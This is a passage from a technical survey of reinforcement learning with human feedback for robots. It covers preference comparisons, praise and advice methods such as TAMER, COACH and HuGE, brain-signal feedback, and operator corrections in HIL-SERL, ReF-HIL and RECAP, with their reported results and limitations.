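In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot has to run to the right, and human feedback clearly outperformed the simulated teacher. The contractors had instructions to prefer the robot that was standing upright or, if neither was, the one with its body higher off the ground, and to consider speed only to break a tie. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found the human version more useful. Ranking by height may have helped because it gives a fallen robot credit for getting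 partly up. If so, much of the expertise came from whoever wrote the instructions, and the contractors only had to apply them.

A learned reward can help even when no human gives the feedback. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents given the true reward. The authors suggest that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards, so the agent is rewarded earlier than it would be under the true reward.

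### Getting more from each answer

The 2017 agents learned from each batch of experience and then discarded it. This is wasteful, but reusing old experience can make training unstable because its rewards come from an outdated reward model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changed, so the agent could reuse all its past experience.

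PEBBLE also trains the agent before a person compares any clips, using a novelty bonus as the only reward. An untrained agent mostly twitches, and a person can convey little about the goal by comparing two clips of twitching. After this initial training, the clips show a wider range of behaviour.

PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher. A re-implementation of the 2017 method did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more answers. PEBBLE also needed fewer trials than the 2017 method, but largely because it reuses experience, which an agent with a written reward can also do.

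The tests with human feedback were small, and the authors acted as the judges. Lee and colleagues taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, while a 2017 paper used 900. Both papers present their backflips as demonstrations and do not measure them on a common scale. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, but used both legs after 200 human comparisons. The benchmark's reward was already easy enough to learn, so the feedback helped by describing walking better.

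### Questions that people can answer

PEBBLE usually selects the pairs of clips for which its reward model puts the probability of preferring one over the other closest to 50%. These comparisons seem the most informative, but they are also likely to be hard for a person, because the two clips may be almost equally good. Experiments with a simulated teacher do not reveal this problem, because the teacher only compares two numbers.

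In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people a reference video of a simulated four-legged robot and asked which of two other videos was closer to it, for 105 pairs. On the closest pairs, the participants could not decide about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on these pairs. Each answer took about seven seconds.

Their method therefore trains an extra network to predict whether a person could tell two behaviours apart. It favours pairs that seem distinguishable and rewards the agent for behaviour that differs visibly from what it did before. It also trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model, because small adjustments to one policy tend to produce similar clips. In tests with a simulated teacher that declined to judge close calls, the method needed fewer questions than earlier methods.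 On the strictest setting, leaving out the reward for distinguishable behaviour more than tripled the number of questions needed.

Those savings require a great many trials. With the published settings, each new policy trains for about 4.9 million simulated steps before the system presents ten questions. That many steps for ten questions is reasonable in a fast simulator but not feasible on a real robot.

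In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of both answers and trials needed. Their system picks pairs of clips in which a robot arm moves noticeably and in different directions. To guide exploration, it also gives the agent a bonus for reaching rarely visited states that rate well under the feedback. On a simulated door-lock task, one version came close to 100% success with 250 answers, while competing methods needed 1,000 or more. Across six tasks, it averaged 88% success after 500,000 steps, compared with 70% after a million for the best competitor.

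A simulated teacher gave all of these answers, so the experiments support the exploration bonus better than they support the claim that people would find the chosen pairs easy. Ni and colleagues also ran their policies on a real arm, where the best one opened a door in 85% of attempts, but they had trained those policies in simulation.

Simulated teachers seem to overstate how well a method works more on some tasks than on others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares simulated and human feedback on seven sets of recorded data. The average score was 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. Most of the drop came from two datasets of a walking robot, including one where the score fell from 108 to 91. Results on the other five barely changed. These agents learned from fixed recordings, so the comparison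 is weak evidence about judges who have to keep up with an agent that is still exploring.

### Starting with a rough reward

An engineer who cannot write a complete reward can often write part of one, such as the distance from a robot's hand to the object. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) keep this rough reward fixed and add a correction learned from comparisons. The rough reward gives the agent some direction before anyone has compared any behaviours. Unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't need a special form to be safe, because the learned correction can outweigh it. In one test, the agent still reached 100% success when the researchers reversed the sign of the rough reward so that it pointed away from the goal.

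Most of these results again relied on a simulated teacher, but in one test five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated arm opening a window. The combined reward led to faster learning and more successes than PEBBLE, though the screen showed each clip's total reward for reference, so the volunteers were not relying on their own judgement alone. Cao and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a physical arm. In a task that involved moving a block to a target, both their policy and PEBBLE's were trained with synthetic answers. Theirs picked up the block and moved it to the target in 85% of attempts after 600,000 simulated steps, while PEBBLE's had not succeeded once after 800,000.

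### Human comparisons on physical robots

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked people to compare attempts at four tasks on a real robot arm, including folding shorts and laying a table. They argue that on long tasks the question "which is better?" has no clear answer. When the robot had to put toast on a plate, for example, one attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, and another might deliver it with the gripper's fingers, without the spatula. Their annotators instead named the qualities that mattered, such as speed or care, and compared the two attempts on each. For the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, under 41 labels.

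Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall verdict, because the annotator watched the videos once and answered several questions. A pair with five judgements would therefore take about two and a half times as long as a pair with one overall verdict. The extra detail helped on the real robot, where the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. In one simulated task, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a rival method given as many overall comparisons as the first had separate judgements.

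Here people mainly contributed a fuller description of the goal. An agent that learned from success and failure alone put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, because its reward didn't account for care. Finding the places was less of a problem because training started from human demonstrations. Torne and colleagues also avoided the kind of algorithm Christiano's team had used because they think it needs too many trials to run on a real robot.

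A system can also obtain comparisons without asking anyone to watch pairs of clips. *OHP-RL* treats an operator's interventions as preference signals. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) generated comparisons automatically from more than a million recordings of robots and people. They ranked a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a recording of the requested task above one of a different task, and a video played forwards above the same video partly rewound. Their reward model also estimates, frame by frame, how much of the task is complete. When they trained it on progress estimates alone, its ranking of attempts in unfamiliar scenes had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct order. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64.

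Unlike most work since 2017, Liang and colleagues directly compared the number of trials their method needed with the number needed when training on a sparse reward. On two simulated tasks that a policy could eventually learn from a sparse reward, their reward model made learning two to four times as efficient. On a real arm, it raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while another general reward model reached 55%. Nobody judged the robot's attempts during that time, but a person still had to put the objects back between attempts.

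## Feedback that guides the search: praise, advice and steering

A reward model defines an agent's goal. Feedback about the goal, such as the comparisons for Hopper's backflip, changes what counts as success. People can also help an agent that already has a goal by giving *guidance*, which is feedback that changes which actions the agent tries.

Praise can guide the search or change the goal, depending on what the algorithm does with it. Suppose a robot looking for the way out of a building turns into an alcove on the side where the exit lies. The trainer sees it getting closer and says "good", meant only as a hint about direction, but the alcove has no door. If the algorithm adds a point to the reward, turning into the alcove becomes part of the goal, and the robot can collect points forever by going in and out, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. If the algorithm only makes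 the robot more likely to turn that way, and reaching the exit is still the only success, the robot searches the alcove, finds nothing and eventually looks elsewhere.

Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, sort methods similarly, by whether human advice changes the reward, the agent's estimates of future reward, its policy, or only its next decision. In the last case, the agent follows the suggestion and learns only from what happens next. Early systems treated praise as reward, but according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), later studies found that treating praise as information about the policy was more efficient.

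### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

TAMER uses no task reward. A trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative signals, and the agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval and ignores later consequences, on the assumption that the trainer's feedback already accounts for them. The robot turns into the alcove because the trainer mistakenly praised that turn, and only further feedback can get it out again.

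In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tested the method on Tetris. Their agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best agents that learned alone. It needed fewer games to learn but did not improve on the best final performance, since programs that practised alone for thousands of games had already cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The human time was modest, as Knox and Stone told trainers in their 2009 experiments to expect about ten minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

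*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep neural network to predict a trainer's approval from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. Because people react late, the algorithm applied each signal to everything the agent had done between a fraction of a second and four seconds earlier. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw, and agents learned less well when the algorithm assumed shorter delays.

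The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes and an expert player's after 15. Six of the nine agents beat the person who trained them. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and such algorithms had failed at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps.

Feedback here saved trials and hours and also improved the final score. But ordinary algorithms were already known to do poorly at Bowling, and Warnell and colleagues tested no other game. The 15 minutes also exclude the time they spent beforehand training the part of the network that processes the screen, using images from random play. The trainer had to watch throughout, so the human time was as long as the training itself.

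The trainers could produce agents that bowled better than they did because it is easier to recognise a good throw than to make one. An agent trained to maximise approval is limited by what its trainer can recognise, but this hardly restricts it in Bowling, where anyone can count fallen pins.

### COACH: praise relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a trainer's opinion of an action can change, although TAMER assumes it is fixed. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares but was not the shortest route.

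People praised the first step of the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the step an average of 9.8 points if the dog had previously walked straight through the green, −18.3 if it had taken the detour all along, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats praise as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action,

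$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is what it can expect from following the policy straight away. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. To an agent that always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best, the same action has an advantage of −1. Praise for the best action also fades to zero as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can stop giving it without the agent unlearning anything.

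In COACH, each positive signal makes the recent actions more likely, and each negative signal makes them less likely. In the alcove, the trainer can praise the turn while it seems an improvement and criticise it later, and COACH is designed to handle this change in feedback. It still learns only from the trainer, so someone has to notice the mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the method reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, provided the feedback matches the advantage.

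Their experiment suggests that real feedback matches the advantage only roughly. One dog had always taken the detour, so taking it again was no better or worse than usual, and the advantage was about zero. Yet people gave this dog the lowest average score of the three.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball. Each took less than two minutes to train. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from simpler parts. It failed at one because it could not apply a reward to a long series of past actions, and at the other because it kept forgetting what it had learned. In one test of TAMER, the trainer taught the robot to stay put with a burst of rewards, and later rewarded it once more for staying. The single reward was smaller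 than the burst, so it lowered the predicted approval for staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. These results show that training can take minutes, but the only trainer was one of the authors, and the comparison was qualitative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft.

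### Policy shaping: counting right and wrong

Policy shaping keeps the task reward and treats human feedback as separate evidence about which action is best. In the method of Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, a trainer labels actions right or wrong. Let $C$ be the probability that any one label is correct, and $\Delta$ the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is the best one is then

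$$\Pr(\text{best}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action is as likely to be best as not before any labels, and if the trainer's mistakes are independent. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" give $\Delta = 2$. If the trainer is correct 80% of the time, the probability that the action is best is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. It is 69% if the trainer is correct 60% of the time, and it stays at 50% for any number of labels if the trainer guesses.

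The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience of the task reward and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the 80% trainer's labels give turning into the alcove 94% and walking on 6%. A robot with no experience of its own turns in 94% of the time. If the visits are fruitless, the hint wastes some time, but once the robot's experience of the reward makes it 99% sure that walking on is better, the combined probability of turning in drops to 14%.

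This correction can fail if the trainer keeps making the same mistake, because the formula treats each repeated label as independent evidence. A trainer convinced that the door is in the alcove will label walking on as wrong every time. After ten such labels, the formula puts the probability that walking on is best at less than one in a million, and 99% certainty from experience no longer outweighs the feedback.

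According to Najar and Chetouani, policy shaping outperformed three earlier ways of combining human feedback with a task reward. Griffith and colleagues report that it also works with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. They tested it on the games Pac-Man and Frogger, but *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a simulated teacher supplied the labels. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how much human time the method would save. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, also objected that counting labels amounts to turning them into values, which Griffith and colleagues said they had avoided.

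### Ruling actions out and nudging them

An adviser can also forbid actions. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an adviser must know to do this safely. Suppose the adviser's estimate of each action's value is off by at most 1 point. The best action may then look 1 point worse than it is, and another action 1 point better. The adviser can therefore forbid any action that looks more than 2 points worse than the apparent best without losing the true best. Every remaining action is at most 4 points worse than the true best.

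They tried such a ban on a simulated taxi that had to find a passenger and deliver them on a ten-by-ten grid. A program standing in for the adviser stopped the taxi from dropping the passenger anywhere but at the destination. This one simple rule removed a large part of the search, and one of the two learning algorithms they tested solved the task after only a few episodes. But if the adviser is less accurate than assumed, a ban may permanently exclude the only good action, because the agent's own experience can't overrule it.

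A trainer can also give corrections, saying "more" or "less" without having to know the right amount. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes another method called COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans), which trains the policy directly on these signals. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, used them only to guide exploration. Their agent shifts its action in the advised direction, and shifts it further when it is less certain. It measures its uncertainty by how much ten versions of its policy disagree. A second network learns to predict the corrected actions. After an initial period, the agent follows a prediction only if its estimated task reward is higher than that of the agent's own choice, so the advice loses influence as the agent improves.

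Scholten and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. With feedback from a simulated teacher, the agent needed fewer episodes and ended with better policies than the same learning algorithm without feedback. Twelve runs with three human participants gave similar results. A method that learned from corrections alone failed when more than 10% of them were wrong, but such errors hardly slowed the agent that used corrections to guide its exploration.

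In the most informative test, the simulated teacher could fly the spacecraft but not land it. The agent still learned to land because it also received the task's reward for landing. An agent trained only to satisfy that teacher would have had no incentive to land.

### HuGE: comparisons that choose where to explore

Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE, separates the search from the learning more strictly. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) introduced it for tasks where the agent must reach a known final state, such as a stack of blocks in the right order. People see two situations the agent has been in and say which is closer to the goal. A network learns from their answers to estimate the distance to the goal, using the same Bradley–Terry model as reward learning.

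The agent then picks a situation it has already reached, favouring those with a short estimated distance, returns to it and explores at random from there. The policy learns from recordings of these attempts, without human judgement. The algorithm treats the place where each attempt ended as if it had been the goal, and the actions as an example of how to reach it. For example, an attempt that ends in the alcove teaches the robot how to get there, but not that the alcove is worth reaching.

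In six simulated tasks with a simulated teacher, HuGE solved problems on which several other methods failed. In block stacking, it ended at an average distance of 0.0 from the goal, while an agent that used comparisons as its reward ended at 6.5. This gain in final performance supports keeping imperfect judgements out of the objective.

The researchers then recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries to guide a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. The volunteers gave 2,678 answers. Thirty answers took less than two minutes on average, so the volunteers' combined time was under three hours. The agent learned faster than it did with the simulated teacher. The volunteers did not have to be roboticists, but as with the Ant robot, part of the expertise came from whoever wrote the instructions, which listed the three steps in order and showed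 a video of a successful attempt.

On a physical arm, the method mainly saved human time. One person gave about 130 answers while the robot learned to pick up and place objects, which would take less than ten minutes at the volunteers' pace. The robot trained for 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures), even though it started from five demonstrations. In a simulated navigation task, the agent needed fewer steps but more answers when it asked for feedback more often. Torne and colleagues suggest asking often on a real robot, where trials are expensive, and rarely in simulation.

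### Whether wrong guidance only wastes time

An agent that treats guidance as its objective can't overcome its trainer's misunderstandings. The HuGE paper claims that with its method, wrong feedback slows the search but does not spoil the final policy. It tests this by adding random errors to a simulated teacher's distances in a four-room building. Even when the errors were large compared with the distance from start to goal, the agent reached the goal, though it took longer. It also succeeded when updates to the distance estimates stopped early.

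Random errors are easier to handle, however, because they point in different directions and partly cancel out. Those that remain spread the search over several places, usually including the right one. People who share a misconception all err in the same direction. HuGE chooses a situation $g$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(g)}$, where $f(g)$ is its estimated distance from the goal and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent relies on the estimates. Suppose the agent must choose between the alcove and the corridor that leads to the exit, and the judges consistently think the alcove is closer. If $\alpha$ times the difference in estimated distance is 2, the agent still explores from the corridor in 12% of attempts. If it is 5, the agent does so once in about 150 attempts, and if it is 10, once in 22,000. At one attempt a minute, the agent would then take an average of 15 days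 to try the corridor for the first time.

So the claim is true in principle, because the agent will eventually try the corridor and no comparison can make it prefer the alcove as a destination. But the judges still influence which recordings exist, and the policy can't learn a route to a place the agent has never visited. The delay may not matter in a fast simulator, but on a robot a long enough delay is a failure. A lower $\alpha$ limits the harm from bad advice but also makes good advice less useful. HuGE's experiments did not include judges who were consistently wrong.

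### Feedback given without deliberate effort

All these methods need someone to press a button or answer a question. Some researchers have tried to use involuntary reactions instead. When a person notices a mistake, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response, the *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a classifier to estimate from such recordings the probability that a person had just seen an error. They multiplied one minus this probability by a weight and added it to the reward of a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles.

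In the last third of training, the arm trained with brain signals succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with rewards only for success and penalties for collisions succeeded in none, and one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%. All three practiced for 150 episodes, so the brain signals produced a better policy than success rewards and collision penalties alone. Results varied widely between runs, although the classifier reading the brain signals was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) found a similar speed-up on a simpler task, reaching past obstacles, but the agent trained with brain signals only sometimes had a higher success rate than one with a sparse reward.

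While training their robot arm, Kim and colleagues replayed brain recordings from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as a brain recording. Because nobody watched this arm learn, it does not show that observers would react to the arm at the right moments.

The signal also goes into the reward, so by the alcove test it is not purely guidance. An arm that never does anything alarming receives the bonus at every step, whether or not it moves the can. The observer would not have to press anything but would still have to wear the electrodes and watch the robot, so the method saves effort but not time.

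## Corrections on physical robots

An operator who takes over a robot's controls guides it more directly than a trainer who praises or advises it, because the robot carries out the better action at once. Researchers use such corrections mainly on physical robots. The case for adding a human starts from the premise that unaided exploration takes too long or does harm, and robots also provide the best support for that premise.

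A physical robot has to stop after every attempt so that a person or a scripted movement can put everything back in place. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to whip one block out of a Jenga tower without knocking the tower over. The robot made about 500 attempts of two seconds each, and a person reset the tower every time. Training took an hour and a quarter, but the robot was moving for only 17 minutes of it.

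Failed attempts can also damage the robot or the things it handles. When the same team's robot inserted a solid-state drive into a computer, for example, a rough movement could have damaged the contact pins. For tasks like this, Luo and colleagues not only had a person at the controls but also limited the force the arm could apply, so that it could try random movements without a hard collision.

### Learning with an operator at the controls

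The team's system is called HIL-SERL, short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning. The paper later appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*, in 2025.

For most tasks, an operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A network learns from the camera images to recognise when the task is complete, and it is usually right more than 95% of the time. This *success classifier* supplies the reward, 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

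During training, the system keeps two collections of recorded steps, called buffers. One holds only human actions, and the other holds everything that happens while the robot practises. Each update draws half of its examples from each buffer. Even if human actions made up a tenth of all recorded steps, they would make up at least half of the examples in every update.

In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot practise while holding a 3D mouse, a knob that moves the arm when pushed or twisted. If the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over for a few steps and then lets go. HIL-SERL stores the operator's actions in both the demonstration buffer and the reinforcement learning buffer, but stores the robot's own actions only in the reinforcement learning buffer.

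From this experience the algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step, it moves its estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for that step, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose there. Only the last step of a successful attempt earns a reward. Early updates therefore raise the value of that step, later ones raise the value of the step before it, and so on back to the start. The operator's actions go through the same calculation as the robot's. They gain a high value only if they lead to a state from which the policy can succeed. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest values, whether a person or the robot first tried them.

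Operators intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. In Luo and colleagues' experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. They advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this inflates the value estimates early in training and can make learning unstable.

### Results on twelve tasks

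Luo and colleagues trained separate policies for 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt over two pulleys. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt, which took 6. Policies that imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on pushing a cable into a clip.

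A hundred successes in a hundred trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The starting positions varied by only a few centimetres, and in some tasks not at all. Luo and colleagues say that they did not test the policies in less orderly surroundings. Within those limits, the robots were reliable and fast, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

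### Copying a correction or learning from its result

For ten of the tasks, the imitation policies came from HG-DAgger, an interactive imitation method in which the robot copies the operator's corrections. Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of interventions in each. Both methods received roughly the same human help, so the large difference in results came mostly from how they used it.

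Suppose a memory card catches on the edge of its slot. The operator lifts it well clear, hesitates, lines it up and lowers it again. An imitation method learns to copy the whole sequence, including the hesitation. If the operator corrects the next jam differently, the method learns a mixture of the two corrections. A reinforcement learning method learns that lifting the card leads to a state from which it can succeed. In its own attempts, it may then find that a much smaller lift also works.

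Discounting also makes the reward higher for quicker solutions. On the memory card task, HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds and the imitation policy took 8.3. Imitation training has no comparable incentive for speed.

The rate at which operators intervened eventually fell to zero with HIL-SERL, but it did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger because the policy was not steadily improving.

*ReF-HIL* tests the effect of imitation more directly, on a task in which a robot routes two branches of a cable. It compares two versions of a reinforcement learning method that keeps the robot's actions close to those people had taken. One version also penalizes any departure from a reference action learned from human data. After about 70 minutes, the version with this penalty succeeded 45% of the time and the version without it 90%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the result fits the explanation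 that continued copying holds a robot back once it could do better than the people it copies.

### When the robot needed corrections

Luo and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with less human help. In the dashboard task, two arms pick up a panel and press its pins into a car dashboard. In the flipping task, the robot holds a pan and has to flip the object in it.

| Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
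|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human data, the robot learned none of the three tasks within the training time allowed. This strongly supports the first premise, but it doesn't show how long the robot would have needed to learn them.

Corrections made a large difference on the first two tasks and none on the third. When a memory card or a panel touches its socket at a slight angle, it can jam. A good demonstrator rarely jams the part, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to free it. Without corrections, the robot has to learn to free the part by itself, and it gets no reward until the part is fully inserted. An operator can show it what to do in the positions where it gets stuck.

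Flipping an object takes less than four seconds, and the decisive movement is over before a person could usefully react. Luo and colleagues describe interventions in this task as "challenging and undesirable". The robot can learn without them by repeating the whole movement with small variations and checking each time whether the object lands the right way up. It must start near a movement that works, which the demonstrations provide. A policy that only imitated the same number of demonstrations succeeded 46% of the time, while two other reinforcement learning methods that used demonstrations but no corrections reached 95% and 97%. The Jenga robot also learned without corrections, from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

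Corrections are therefore most useful when small errors lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover and the robot has to react continuously to recover. For a short movement that the robot can plan in advance, demonstrations and practice may be enough.

The comparison doesn't hold human time constant, however. At ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take a little over half an hour. An operator who watches for mistakes has to stay for most of the training, which took an hour and a half for the memory card and two hours for the dashboard. In the dashboard task, a person had to be there for some of that time anyway to reset the parts after each attempt.

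### The same method in other laboratories

In September 2026, a team at Tsinghua University published much worse results for HIL-SERL. The *ReF-HIL* paper compares it with HG-DAgger and the team's own method on five other tasks, starting from the same 20 demonstrations for each. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
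| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a two-branched cable | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

Here HIL-SERL did worse than imitation with corrections on every task, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues had found.

The new method still learns from reward, but it makes more use of successful human attempts. It first estimates how much future reward the actions in those attempts lead to, and penalizes the robot's value estimates when they fall below that level. It also lowers the values of the actions just before an intervention. Finally, it sets a boundary around the kinds of action people have taken in each situation. The robot can choose whatever seems best within that boundary, and the algorithm steers it back if it goes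 outside.

Training time probably explains part of the gap. The ReF-HIL paper is mainly about learning quickly, and its method reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes. Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for two and a half hours on a task that, like the plug task, involved picking up and inserting a connector. A sparse reward takes time to affect value estimates for the early steps of a long task. After about five minutes on the cable task, a version of ReF-HIL without the human value estimates had sensible values for the last steps but far too low ones for earlier steps. A policy that copies corrections doesn't have to wait for these estimates, so it may be ahead after an hour but behind after three. Another reinforcement learning method in the comparison also did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, which fits this explanation.

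The team also had to adapt the public HIL-SERL code to a different robot. Luo and colleagues attribute their results to carefully integrating many parts, from the camera views to the arm's controller, and researchers testing a competing method have less reason to get every detail right. The operators' habits may have mattered too. In ReF-HIL, an operator may keep control until the task is finished, and the method learns well from such takeovers. If the operators did the same while training HIL-SERL, they gave it the kind of data its designers advise against.

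The tasks also differed, and some may be harder for HIL-SERL. Chance is hard to rule out too, because the paper's error margins come from testing the same finished policy in three batches of 20 attempts. They don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

Results from other teams fall between these extremes. HIL-SERL averaged 81% success on five tasks in *UniIntervene* (2026) and 66.7% on six tasks in *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 58% on five tasks, ranging from 85% for pressing down a toaster handle to 10% for moving a part from one peg to another. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human operator with an automatic one and compares the two systems by how long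 each takes to reach 100% success.

All four papers propose an alternative or an addition to HIL-SERL, so they may understate what it can do. Even allowing for that, the Tsinghua scores are unusually low. The method seems to work in many laboratories, but new adopters should not expect 100% on every task after two hours.

### Adding practice to a large pretrained model

HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied a similar combination of demonstrations, corrections and autonomous practice to $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a large vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their training method, RECAP, then improved it on longer tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

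The robot attempts the job many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done, and treats a failed attempt as if a very large number remained. The system judges the robot's actions by these predictions. Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps at one moment and 300 remaining steps 50 steps later. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions have an advantage of +50.

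RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. It trains the model to produce actions that match a given label, and during deployment it always gives the model the "positive" label. The model can therefore learn from poor attempts without copying them.

RECAP makes an exception for the expert's corrections, labeling them all positive regardless of its predictions. It therefore imitates the corrections and uses the reward to sort through the robot's own practice. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, although *GAINS* (2026) notes that real interventions are often late or inconsistent. Amin and colleagues use corrections to fix large mistakes and help the robot find new solutions, but they do not expect corrections to solve everything. A takeover disrupts the job, and they doubt that even an expert can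 use one to improve something as subtle as overall speed.

RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after it had learned each job only from demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The espresso training used 429 attempts with corrections and 414 without, and the comparison doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

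A test on folding T-shirts and shorts gives a better idea of what practice can do alone. In each of two rounds, four robots together made 300 attempts without corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by half over both rounds. The researchers left out corrections partly because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert, which made it hard to correct. Operators may therefore have least to offer when a robot approaches their level. People still had to supply the original demonstrations and say which attempts had succeeded.

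In a stricter test, the robot learned to fold one shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding 97% of the time. This is weaker evidence about practice alone because the appendix lists several hundred attempts with corrections, although according to the main text the robot learned without intervention data.

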